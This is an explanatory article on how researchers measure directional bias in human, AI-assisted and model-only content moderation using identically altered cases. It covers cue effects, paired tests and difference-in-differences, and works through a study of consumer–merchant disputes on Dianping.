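# Human bias in AI-assisted moderation: comparing human and AI-assisted judgments of identically altered cases

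## AI-assisted moderation and what counts as bias

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the law and the service's rules, and acting on the result. Employees, contractors and volunteers do this work, and software has long done part of it. In AI-assisted moderation, a person still judges the case but can draw on an AI system's output. That system is increasingly a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can produce a written opinion on whether a given post breaks a given rule.

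Human moderators sometimes respond to features of a case that should not matter. For example, a complaint may seem stronger because it quotes a rule, contains a threat or is longer than the reply. AI suggestions might correct this tendency, leave it unchanged, strengthen it, or add one that people working alone do not have. Researchers cannot tell from overall accuracy which of these happens, so they change one such feature of a case and show both versions to people working alone, people working with AI suggestions, and models working alone. The feature they add or change is called a *cue*, and the controlled edit, which leaves the core facts of the case unchanged, is called a *perturbation*.

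### What a moderator decides

In the most familiar kind of moderation, the moderator compares a post with a rule and keeps it, removes it, or sometimes chooses a milder option such as limiting its reach. In a dispute, the moderator must judge which party is more credible. When a restaurant contests a customer's bad review, for example, the moderator has to weigh two accounts of the same event. Disputes between consumers and merchants on the Chinese review site Dianping are of this kind.

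In either case the rule determines which features count. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separates three criteria that moderation benchmarks often merge into one label: how offensive the wording is, whether the author is promoting harm, and whether the text gives usable instructions for causing it. Swear words are evidence of offensive wording but nearly irrelevant to whether the text gives usable instructions. Calling a feature irrelevant, or a response to it biased, therefore requires stating which criterion the moderator had to apply.

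### Where a language model enters the work

A model can sort the queue before any person sees a case. *The New York Times* has used an older kind of machine-learning model this way since 2017. According to *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026), the model estimates the probability that the paper's moderators would reject each reader comment. The comments appear as dots on a histogram of those probabilities, and moderators read samples from different parts of it. Language models now do similar work. According to TechRound, Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 describes language models that remove apparently harmless posts from the review queue when their confidence is high.

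Bias at this stage is hard to detect afterwards, because a post that leaves the queue never gets a human verdict to compare with the model's. Rajadesingan found that the quality of published comments hardly changed after the *Times* adopted its system; the largest shift on any measure was 1.17 percentage points. But the data contained only comments that the *Times* had published, so they cannot show whether an irrelevant feature made rejection more likely.

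The model can instead suggest a verdict on each case and leave the final decision to a person. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, considered this too slow for large volumes of low-stakes comments and tested a compromise. They asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules identifying the kinds of comment on which a toxicity model could be trusted. The model then flagged only comments covered by the rules, and a larger share of its flags were correct than when it worked without them. People's judgment still shapes the outcome, but they decide in advance for whole groups of comments, and no one reviews an individual comment before the model flags it.

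An AI system can also help reviewers by giving reasons. The system at the *Times* indicates why moderators would probably reject a comment, for example because it is inflammatory or insubstantial. A verdict alone pushes a reviewer toward one side, while a reason can also direct attention to a particular part of the case. If the reason treats an irrelevant rule citation as evidence, a reviewer who would have skipped over the citation may give it weight. A reason that points out that the citation is irrelevant could lead a reviewer to give it less weight.

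Finally, the model can decide alone, with people reviewing cases only when a user appeals or staff audit a sample. This removes the reviewer's susceptibility to cues but not the model's. Zhang and colleagues found that four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language as unsafe and to miss hostile intent that the wording did not make plain. On one set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of those unsafe by wording and 25% of those unsafe by intent. The reference labels came from another model's scores, which human annotators checked on a sample, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The pattern is still relevant to any cue that works through surface wording.

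### How large platforms divide the work

Large platforms are moving from AI-assisted toward automated moderation, though at different speeds. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, wherever it consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), summarising *Financial Times* reporting, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company expects them to handle nine in ten requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

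According to the same article, Meta trained these models partly on earlier decisions by human reviewers. This makes *inheritance* possible, where a bias passes from one judge to another through training labels or advice. If past reviewers gave too much weight to a threat or a quoted rule, a model trained on their decisions may do the same.

TikTok automates most of its removals. In the first quarter of 2026 it took down 184.0 million videos worldwide, and automated systems detected and removed 178.0 million (97%) of them, up from 87% the quarter before, according to IT-Online. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million videos. These figures cover all kinds of automation, not specifically language models. The number of human moderators TikTok has for the EU has fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks (*TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the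 EU*, 2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a record of each restriction they impose and state whether automation played a part. Outsiders often cannot tell from these records whether a given removal was decided by a person, a model, or a person after a model's suggestion. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million such records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok handled 91% of its cases by fully automated means. X marked almost every decision as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because practically all of the decisions were made on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but classified no records as fully automated.

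The platforms' claims about quality also don't answer the question of bias. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's finding, from its own tests, that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Employees quoted in the same article say that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Both could be true, because an average error rate doesn't show which way the errors fall. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in a batch of disputes, 50 in favour of each side. A system that makes 87 mistakes, all in favour of merchants, makes 13% fewer mistakes than the humans, but its mistakes are far more one-sided.

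### Inconsistency, threshold and directional bias

People use the word "bias" for several faults with different causes and remedies. One is inconsistency, where a reviewer removes a post on Monday but would have kept it on Friday, with no pattern in the changes. Inconsistency makes individual decisions unreliable, but it favours nobody over many cases, and pooling several reviewers' votes reduces it. Pooling does not reduce errors that all the reviewers share.

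Another is a stricter or laxer general threshold. Two reviewers may rank posts in exactly the same order of seriousness and still disagree about where removal should begin. Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, call this rater severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use Rasch models, a family of statistical models, to separate it from the quality of the thing that people are rating. In its simplest form a Rasch model for safety ratings is

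log-odds that rater *j* marks conversation *i* unsafe = *u*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ

where *u*ᵢ is how unsafe the conversation looks to raters in general and *t*ⱼ is the rater's own threshold. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no".) A strict rater has a low *t*ⱼ and marks more conversations unsafe, whatever they contain.

A 2025 Rasch analysis of 36,400 human safety ratings illustrates how much thresholds can differ. The ratings came from 104 people, who each judged 350 conversations between Google's LaMDA, a conversational language model, and users trying to provoke it into unsafe replies. Asian raters marked 39.1% as unsafe, white raters 28.7%, and raters of other backgrounds 33.9%. Because everyone judged the same conversations, the material cannot explain the gap. The groups were small, with 21 Asian and 25 white raters. The difference between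 these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the difference between Asian raters and the third group was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The gaps also varied by topic, so a person's threshold may vary by topic too.

The percentages show a difference between raters, which is in one sense a racial bias in the ratings, but they do not show which raters were right. Nobody altered the conversations, so the ratings also cannot show that any particular feature made a rater more likely to answer "unsafe".

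A *directional bias* is a systematic shift of judgments toward one side, caused by a feature that should not affect the decision. It can occur at any threshold. Suppose an experimenter lengthens every post in a set with empty filler. A strict reviewer removes 40% of the posts both before and after the change, while a lenient reviewer removes 20% of the originals and 30% of the longer versions. Length has biased only the lenient reviewer, even though that reviewer removes fewer posts in both rounds.

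The distinction matters for AI assistance because a model's suggestions could easily change all three faults at once. They could make reviewers more consistent and somewhat stricter but leave the influence of a cue unchanged or strengthen it.

### Five possible results of adding AI

The size of a directional bias is the *cue effect*, which is the average judgment of the altered cases minus that of the original cases. In an invented example, reviewers decide disputes between customers and merchants, and the cue is a sentence in which the merchant quotes a platform rule irrelevant to the dispute. The percentages below are the share of disputes in which reviewers side with the merchant.

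| Result of adding AI | People alone: original → altered | People with AI: original → altered | Cue effect, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 40% → 50% | 40% → 40% | 10 → 0 points |
| Reduced | 40% → 50% | 40% → 44% | 10 → 4 points |
| Preserved | 40% → 50% | 30% → 40% | 10 → 10 points |
| Amplified | 40% → 50% | 40% → 58% | 10 → 18 points |
| Newly introduced | 40% → 40% | 40% → 47% | 0 → 7 points |

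In the "preserved" row, AI assistance has shifted reviewers' threshold, making them less favourable to merchants in both original and altered cases, but the quoted rule still adds ten points to support for the merchant. Someone who looked only at the altered cases would see that support fall from 50% to 40% and might wrongly conclude that the AI had removed the bias. They could just as easily mistake an equal rise in support across original and altered cases for amplification of the bias.

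The cue effect could also change sign, for example from plus 10 points to minus 6, if reviewers using AI began to hold the quoted rule against the merchant. A new bias would then have replaced the old one. *Amplification* refers only to a larger effect in the same direction.

### Support scales, neutral answers and paired tests

Many experiments use a scale with more than two answers. A five-point support scale might offer strong support for the customer (−2), mild support for the customer (−1), neither side (0), mild support for the merchant (+1) and strong support for the merchant (+2). Researchers can then average the scores. The middle option is the *neutral answer*. A reviewer may choose it because the evidence is balanced, because they are unsure, or because they tend to avoid the ends of any scale, a habit that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call centrality.

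An average on such a scale may not show how reviewers' answers changed. It rises by half a point whether half the reviewers move from neutral to mild support for the merchant or half move from mild to strong support. The number of neutral answers falls only in the first case.

A *paired test* is a statistical test on the differences between two judgments of the same case. Suppose reviewers score five disputes at −2, −1, 0, +1 and +1. With the irrelevant rule added, the same disputes score −1, 0, 0, +2 and +1. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.6. The p-value is the probability of getting a mean difference at least this far from zero by chance alone if the rule had no effect. Here it is about 0.07, so five disputes are too few to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

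Pairing helps because disputes differ widely. The original scores run from −2 to +1, a spread much wider than the effect of the cue, and subtracting each original score from that of its altered version removes this spread from the comparison. Researchers often express the size of the effect as *d_z*, the mean of the paired differences divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary. In the example, *d_z* is 0.6 divided by 0.55, or about 1.1. A large *d_z* means that the shift is large relative to its variation from case to case, so a shift of a tenth of a point can produce one if nearly every case moves by about that much.

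What a paired test shows depends on which two judgments it compares. Comparing judgments of the original and altered versions of a case, made by the same kind of reviewer, tests whether the altered cue affects the verdict. Comparing judgments of the same altered case made with and without AI tests whether assistance changed the verdict, which can happen without any change in bias.

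## How identical alterations measure bias and help locate its source

Researchers can measure a directional bias without knowing the right verdict in any case. If the added cue is irrelevant, the right verdict is the same with and without it, so a systematic difference between judgments of the two versions must be a mistake. Accuracy is harder to measure without knowing the right verdicts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a way to compare how often people alone, people with AI and AI alone are wrong. In the settings it covers, researchers can estimate how much AI recommendations raise or lower people's error rate, but not the error rate itself.

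In return, everything depends on the edit. If it changes something that should matter, a difference in judgments may be entirely reasonable.

### Making and assigning the altered cases

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, applied the method to disputes on Dianping. They chose 100 disputes from about 60,000, taking 20 from each of the five most common topics. The users who vote on such cases had found the consumer more reasonable in half of the 100 and the merchant more reasonable in the other half. This balance leaves room for judgments to move either way. If nearly everyone already gave the merchant strong support, a cue in the merchant's favour could hardly raise the score, and the measured effect would be too small.

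Each edit added or changed a single cue in one party's statement. In one dispute, a customer complained about the prices, the entry limits and the separate bills at a newly opened bakery. One altered version added that the prices went against the "Merchant Pricing Guidelines". Another added a link that led nowhere to the bakery's reply. If a version had contained both, nobody could have told which one changed the verdict.

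Li and colleagues then made the corresponding edit to the other party's statement for nine of their ten cues. The tenth cue, the order of the two statements, isn't specific to either party. Each dispute therefore had 19 altered versions, for a total of 1,900.

Finally, they assigned people and versions at random. Half of the 50 participants worked alone and half received suggestions. Each participant saw only one version of any dispute, because someone who read both would probably notice the extra sentence and might guess its purpose. But this means the two judgments in a pair come from different people, so part of the difference between them comes from how those people judge. Random assignment spreads strict and lenient people evenly across the versions on average, but the split can be quite uneven in a small experiment.

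### The cue effect and the difference in differences

An experiment can measure the cue effect for people working alone, *E*(alone), for people with AI suggestions, *E*(assisted), and for the model alone, *E*(model). Each effect is the average judgment for the altered cases minus the average judgment for the original ones.

The effect of assistance on the bias is the *difference in differences*:

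*D* = *E*(assisted) − *E*(alone)

Each cue effect already excludes the merits of the disputes and the reviewers' general threshold. Subtracting *E*(alone) also removes the bias that people have without AI assistance. *D* indicates amplification if it has the same sign as that bias.

The formula for *D* does not include *E*(model). Reviewers can ignore a large bias in a model, and a model with no bias can still change how they respond to a cue.

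In this invented example, the cue is again an irrelevant platform rule, and positive scores on the five-point support scale favour the merchant. The table shows average judgments, with cue effects in brackets.

| Judge | Original | Merchant quotes the rule | Customer quotes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.10 | +0.40 (+0.30) | −0.10 (−0.20) |
| People with AI | 0.00 | +0.50 (+0.50) | −0.40 (−0.40) |
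| Model alone | −0.05 | +0.55 (+0.60) | −0.55 (−0.50) |

When the merchant quotes the rule, *D* is 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20. When the customer quotes it, *D* is −0.40 − (−0.20) = −0.20. Both are amplification, because quoting the rule helps whichever party quotes it, and helps more when reviewers have AI suggestions.

Detecting amplification takes much more data than detecting the bias itself. *D* combines four averages, each with its own random error, while a cue effect combines two. If all four are equally precise, *D* is about 1.4 times as noisy as a single cue effect. An experiment just large enough to detect a bias of 0.30 would need about eight times as many judgments in each condition to detect a change of 0.15 in that bias.

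### Why each side needs its own result

Suppose the researchers in the example had pooled the two kinds of altered case. The average cue effect would be +0.05 for people alone (from +0.30 and −0.20), for people with AI (from +0.50 and −0.40), and for the model. They would report a tiny bias toward merchants that was the same with and without AI, although the quoted rule's effect was about twice as large with AI.

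The pooled figure answers a narrower question: whether the cue favours merchants no matter who uses it. To find out whether a cue helps its user, researchers have to reverse the sign for one side before averaging. If *m* is the cue effect when the merchant uses the cue and *c* is the effect when the customer does, then

average shift toward the merchant = (*m* + *c*) / 2

average advantage to the party using the cue = (*m* − *c*) / 2

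In the example, the advantage is 0.25 points for people alone, 0.45 for people with AI and 0.55 for the model.

A real cue can help whichever party uses it. Among reviewers with suggestions, Li and colleagues found that an empty link in the consumer's review raised the share of "support the consumer" answers by 3.3 percentage points, while a link in the merchant's reply raised both levels of support for the merchant. Other cues may favour the same party whoever uses them. For example, a merchant's threat may seem official and a customer's merely angry, so both would help the merchant. The two averages together distinguish these patterns, but reporting *m* and *c* themselves is simplest.

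### Edits that add evidence or change too much

Some edits add relevant facts. To test the influence of compensation, Li and colleagues had the bakery mention free snacks and small gifts for customers who could not get in. If the reviewer has to decide which party behaved more reasonably, this offer counts in the bakery's favour, so a shift toward the bakery need not be a bias. One participant said in an interview that compensation showed the merchant's sincerity and sense of responsibility. Another called a consumer's request for a discount an unreasonable demand unrelated to the facts of the conflict. The compensation edits to the two sides were therefore not symmetrical, because one party was offering compensation and the other was asking for it.

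An empty link is a cleaner cue because it contains nothing to assess, but even a cue with no relevant content can change what people believe about the rest of the case. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a survey that asks whether respondents would support attacking a country described as "a democracy" or "not a democracy". Respondents who read "a democracy" also become more likely to think the country is in Europe, so their answers reflect more than their views on democracy. Two versions are *information equivalent* if they leave beliefs about such background features the same. In a dispute, reviewers might infer that a merchant who quotes a rule also keeps proper records. The cue would still have a real effect, but researchers would have to decide whether that inference is a bias or a sensible guess.

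Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests. Here, that means asking reviewers about background facts that the edit should not affect, such as how long the merchant has been in business. If the answers differ between versions, the edit has changed more than intended. They also tested remedies and found that asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background details in both versions helped only for those details and closely related ones. Writing a scenario in which chance determines the feature of interest tended to help with all the background details, though it raises other problems. In moderation, researchers could tell reviewers that the platform's form inserts the rule into replies at random. Reviewers could then infer nothing about the merchant from the rule, but this would also come close to telling them to ignore it.

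Rewriting a passage can also change features that the experimenter did not intend to change. If a language model is asked to make an angry complaint polite and also corrects the spelling, reviewers may be responding to the spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model turns the polite version back into an angry one, and the researchers compare the two rewritten versions instead of using the original. Both have correct spelling, so its effect cancels out. This works if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score does not depend on the tone.

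Correcting for side changes afterwards with statistics is harder. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that a statistical description of the text detailed enough to capture every side change will also capture the cue, which leaves no variation to measure. A cruder description misses some side changes.

Rewriting a comment can change the right verdict. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase harmful comments and then checked samples by hand. The paraphrase had made 19 of 200 comments harmless in one group of datasets and 16 of 100 in another. A moderator would have been right to change the verdict on those comments. People can catch such failures before the experiment starts. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students checked 500 pairs of original and edited answers, with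 three students rating whether each edit had preserved the facts and overall quality. They checked only edits that reworded the answer to change its length or emotional tone, because the other five kinds left the original prose untouched.

Language models may change their answers when someone merely rewords a text, so even a clean edit needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing each edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes the same share of the words. On MedPerturb, a medical dataset of altered cases, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect against this baseline. The datasets were small, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, so the tests could have missed real effects.

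This kind of instability inflates the number of changed verdicts more than it inflates the cue effect, since random changes in both directions largely cancel in an average. An added sentence can still shift verdicts in one direction for reasons unrelated to the intended cue. Most of Li and colleagues' edits lengthened one party's statement, and length is itself one of their ten cues. Researchers could isolate the influence of a quoted rule by comparing it with an equally long sentence that contains no rule.

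A judge that answers "neutral" to everything also has a cue effect of zero. To detect such judges, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for models that grade text, combines edits that should not matter, such as new formatting, with edits that reverse the meaning and should therefore reverse the verdict. A moderation experiment could similarly include a version in which the customer produces a receipt that proves the complaint. If reviewers ignore the receipt as well as the quoted rule, their cue effect of zero does not show that they are unbiased in any useful sense.

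### What each comparison identifies

If the edits are sound, *D* shows that assistance changed a bias, but not how. The AI's suggestion might have repeated the cue, or reviewers might have been less careful because they thought an AI had already checked the case. Researchers can distinguish between such explanations by varying the advice.

| What the judge gets | Compare its cue effect with | What the comparison identifies |
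|---|---|---|
| No advice | Zero | The bias people have on their own |
| Cue-blind advice, written from the original case | No advice | Whether advice changes people's own response to the cue, since it cannot contain the cue's influence |
| Advice generated from the altered case | Cue-blind advice | How much bias reaches people through the advice |
| The same advice labelled as human | The same advice labelled as AI | How much depends on believing that an AI wrote it |
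| Uninformative advice, with no verdict or reasons | No advice | The effect of receiving any message at all |
| The case only, judged by the model alone | Zero | The model's own bias, which reviewers may or may not adopt |

The difference between cue-blind advice and advice generated from the altered case can decide the result of an experiment. Suppose reviewers simply blend their own judgment with the advice, giving the advice a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Then

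*E*(assisted) = (1 − *w*) × *E*(alone) + *w* × *E*(advice)

where *E*(advice) is the cue's effect on the advice itself. In the invented example, the figures for people with AI fit a weight of two thirds. When the merchant quotes the rule, the formula gives ⅓ × 0.30 + ⅔ × 0.60 = 0.50. With cue-blind advice *E*(advice) is zero, and the same reviewers giving the advice the same weight would have a cue effect of only ⅓ × 0.30 = 0.10. One experiment would find that AI amplifies the bias and the other that AI greatly reduces it.

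Real reviewers may not simply blend their own judgment with the advice. If cue-blind advice supports the merchant on other grounds, they could take the quoted rule more seriously because the advice seems to confirm it. The formula is still a useful benchmark, because simple blending cannot explain a cue effect that grows under cue-blind advice.

Li and colleagues used cue-blind advice in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people prepared the suggestions but participants believed an AI had written them. The researchers based each suggestion on the site users' verdict and reasons for the original dispute. The original and altered versions came with the same suggested verdict, but the style of the reasons varied at random between three options. This design can test whether supposed AI advice changes how people respond to a cue, but not what happens when the cue affects a real model's advice.

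Studies should test the label on the advice separately because labels affect how people value identical text. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) randomly assigned people to see financial advice with the correct source label, no label or a wrong one. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality, a moderate effect, when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. Changing the label on experts' advice made comparatively little difference. These experiments measured opinions of the advice, so they do not show that a label changes how strongly people respond to a cue in the case.

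The first and last rows of the table show whether people and models share a bias, and sometimes they do not. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed news comments to 505 people and three language models, varying only the authorship label. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people gave comments containing a fallacy an average of 2.40 without a label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". They rated sound comments similarly under every label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. Averaging over all the comments would have understated the effect on people, which was confined to the flawed ones.

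### Cue invariance: a worked design

A similar design for models working alone comes from Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?* They call a judge *cue-invariant* if changing an irrelevant cue affects neither its verdicts nor its explanations while the texts stay the same. In symbols,

Pr(verdict | texts, cue) = Pr(verdict | texts)

E[φ(explanation) | texts, cue] = E[φ(explanation) | texts]

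where Pr is a probability, E is an average and φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the label. The first condition is stricter than a cue effect of zero. If a cue pushes half of the neutral answers to one side and half to the other, the average stays the same, but the judge is not cue-invariant.

Tapwal and colleagues asked five small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, to choose the better of two summaries of a document or declare a tie. The cue was a label on each summary that named either a language model or a traditional program as its source. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other written by the same language model. Two people checked 100 pairs. One called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

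The table shows the average results for the five models when they gave a verdict directly. Each model judged 1,000 pairs in each condition.

| Condition | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | 50.6% chose summary 1 |
| Truth | Summary 1 "language model", summary 2 "traditional" | 92.2% chose summary 1 |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped | 86.2% chose summary 1 |
| Placebo | Credible but uninformative badges | 75.8% chose summary 1 |
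| Reveal-After | Flip first, then Truth | 80.8% of verdicts changed after the reveal |

The models were clearly not cue-invariant. Both arrangements of the labels moved their choices toward summary 1, whereas a simple preference for the "language model" label would have moved them toward summary 2 when the labels were swapped. As with the two sides of a dispute, half the difference between Truth and Flip, 3.0 points, is the effect of which summary has which label. The average of Truth and Flip minus Blind, 38.6 points, is the effect of having labels at all. Tapwal and colleagues describe the results as anchoring on labels, yet the content of the labels accounts for little of the shift. It is unclear why labels of any kind should favour summary 1, especially as Tapwal and colleagues report presenting the summaries in random order. An experiment with only the Blind and Truth conditions would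 have made the models look strongly biased toward text by language models.

The Reveal-After result is also ambiguous. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in every pair under Flip, then changed 76% of its verdicts after being told that the language model wrote summary 1. But it had also chosen summary 1 every time under Truth, so the correction itself may have prompted the change. A further condition, in which the second message only repeats the first labels, would test this.

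Tapwal and colleagues also tested two other ways of asking for a verdict. In the first, they told the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The models then declared many ties under Blind, but most of those ties disappeared when labels were present. In the second, *Proof-Before-Preference*, the model writes notes with quotations from the texts and then scores the summaries from those notes alone. The models declared ties in 82–94% of pairs under Blind and in almost the same share under Truth, Flip and Placebo. The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text. This raised the share of verdicts for that summary by 4 to 11 points with direct verdicts, 9 to 14 points with the list of criteria and at most 2 points with Proof-Before-Preference.

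That makes Proof-Before-Preference promising, but a tie was nearly always the right answer for these pairs, so a procedure that made models reluctant to choose would also have done well. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. Its models are also far smaller than today's leading models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave as moderators.

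### Why similar biases do not prove inheritance

Suppose an audit finds that a platform's reviewers and its model both favour whoever quotes a rule. If the model learned from the reviewers' past decisions, as Meta's reportedly did in part, it may have inherited their bias. It could also have learned to favour people who quote rules from other training text, in which they may often win arguments. Or the reviewers and the model could both be responding to the length the quotation adds, or to something in the edit that really is evidence. Each of these explanations predicts the same two cue effects, so the effects alone can't show which is correct.

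In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) experimentally separated two possible sources of bias in language models. Developers first train a model on a large body of general text (pretraining), then on a smaller set of examples of following instructions (finetuning). The researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned in the question, by comparing answers to prompts with and without the biasing element. If the biases came from the instructions, models trained on the same instructions should show similar biases.

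The finetuned models' biases were more alike when the models shared a pretrained model than when they shared finetuning instructions. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. Both scores indicate weak separation, but Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in a second pair of models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. A model's bias can therefore match that of the people who produced its finetuning data and still come mostly from elsewhere. Models could still inherit bias from moderators' labels, since this study used general instructions and its two main models differed in architecture as well as pretraining text.

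To show that a model inherits bias from its training labels, researchers have to vary the labels, for example by training some copies of the model on decisions that favour rule-quoters and others on decisions that do not. To show that reviewers pick up bias from the model's advice, researchers have to vary the advice. They would give all reviewers the same altered dispute, but randomly assign them advice based on either the original or the altered version. If reviewers who get the advice based on the altered version favour the rule-quoting party more, the extra bias came through the advice. This test would not show where the model got its bias.

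## An experiment on disputes between consumers and merchants

Li and colleagues' experiment on Dianping disputes examined which cues bias people toward the more powerful party, which the researchers took to be the merchant, and whether AI suggestions change those biases. It compared people who judged cases alone with people who received advice that ignored these cues and believed that an AI had written it. No model wrote the advice or judged the cases. The researchers concluded that suggestions weakened most of the biases, strengthened one and introduced another. Virginia Tech (2026) lists the study among the full papers at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

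### Where the disputes came from

Dianping and its affiliate Meituan, a food delivery company, have asked users to vote on contested reviews since 2020, according to Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* describes how this works at Meituan. A merchant who considers a bad review unfair can appeal, and users then vote on whether the review should appear on the merchant's page. If more than 11 users vote, the majority decides, and the platform settles ties. Over 6 million people, most of them college students, have registered as jurors. To qualify, they must pass a test of five practice cases.

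The 100 disputes in the experiment concerned food, beauty, entertainment, sports and hotels. Each came with the consumer's review, the merchant's reply, the result of the vote and the voters' reasons.

The votes do not reliably show which party was right. One user told Sixth Tone that jurors sometimes seemed to go by the parties' tone and attitude, or voted for the funnier comment. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, Kwan and colleagues found that jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to side with the seller in the same case. This gap shrank by 95% as jurors' experience rose from none to the median level. A cue's effect can be measured even if some votes are mistaken, because the measurement doesn't require knowing the right verdict. But in this experiment, the votes also determined which party the advice supported.

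### Ten cues from a theory of social power

The cues come from a theory by the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who distinguished several sources of one person's power over another. Li and colleagues used six: a recognised position or rule (legitimate power), threats (coercive), benefits (reward), skill (expert), admiration or a sense of belonging (referent) and control of information (informational).

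Three of the researchers first read 25 of the disputes and marked wording that seemed to express any of these. They found 38 kinds of expression and merged them into ten. They then separately coded another 25 disputes, and their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So although the researchers wrote the sentences they added, the kinds of cues in them are ones that consumers and merchants use.

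In the bakery dispute, the customer objected to the prices, entry limits and separate bills, and suspected the shop of buying good reviews. The bakery replied that its opening offers had attracted more people than expected, that it had limited entry to keep the shop comfortable, and that separate bills gave customers bigger discounts.

One altered version adds a threat to the customer's review, "I'm so calling this place out online!", and keeps the bakery's reply the same. Another keeps the original review but adds technical language to the reply. The bakery now says it made "dynamic adjustments based on real-time traffic" and used "a high-frequency diversion mechanism", which adds little to its earlier statement that it limited entry. The table gives one example of each cue.

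| Cue, with the researchers' name for it | Source of power | Edit to the bakery dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted rule (legitimate claim) | Legitimate | Customer says the prices break pricing guidelines |
| Empty link (authority citation) | Legitimate | Bakery links to "the rules", but the link leads nowhere |
| Threat (punishment threat) | Coercive | Customer threatens to expose the bakery online |
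| Compensation | Reward | Bakery mentions free snacks and small gifts |
| Technical language (expert knowledge) | Expert | Bakery describes its queue in jargon |
| Majority opinion (group preference) | Referent | Customer says friends have complained too |
| Order of statements | Informational | Bakery's reply comes first |
| Tone | Informational | Bakery apologises and writes more politely |
| Comparison (choice trap) | Informational | Customer says the bakery next door is better and fairly priced |
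| Length | Informational | Customer adds that the elevator was out of service |

The broken elevator has no bearing on whether the bakery treated its customers fairly, but complaints from friends would be relevant evidence if they were true, and so would better bread at a fair price next door. The polite version of the reply changes more than the tone, because it also promises to improve the service. As with compensation, a shift in judgments after any of these last three edits could be partly reasonable.

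### Participants and judgments

The 50 participants were volunteers recruited online. Their average age was 26, and 60% had a master's degree or higher. Nearly all had used platforms like Dianping for more than two years, but they were not professional moderators. Each made 70 judgments within a week and received 50 yuan. They were advised to take a break after ten judgments a day. For each dispute, they chose one of five answers, from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer, based on which party seemed more reasonable and credible.

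Participants saw only the two statements, plus the suggestion if they were in the assisted group. Jurors at Meituan also see order details, the history of negotiations and the merchant's supporting evidence, according to Sixth Tone. Cues in the wording may therefore matter more in the experiment than on the platform.

Each group of 25 made 1,750 judgments. About 13% of these concerned original cases, which is slightly more than two judgments per original in each group. The 1,900 altered versions averaged only 0.8 judgments each per group, so many versions had no judgment from one of the groups.

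The researchers paired judgments by dispute, so they still had roughly 75 to 100 pairs for each cue. There are never more pairs than disputes, which indicates that the researchers combined the versions in which the consumer used a cue with those in which the merchant did. The main tests therefore measure whether a cue shifts support toward merchants overall, not whether it helps the party that uses it.

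Li and colleagues calculated that they needed 54 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of *d_z* = 0.5. Only one of the 20 effects in their main tests was that large. With 95 pairs, a test would miss a true effect of *d_z* = 0.25 about one time in three, so a non-significant result in this experiment is weak evidence that a cue has no effect.

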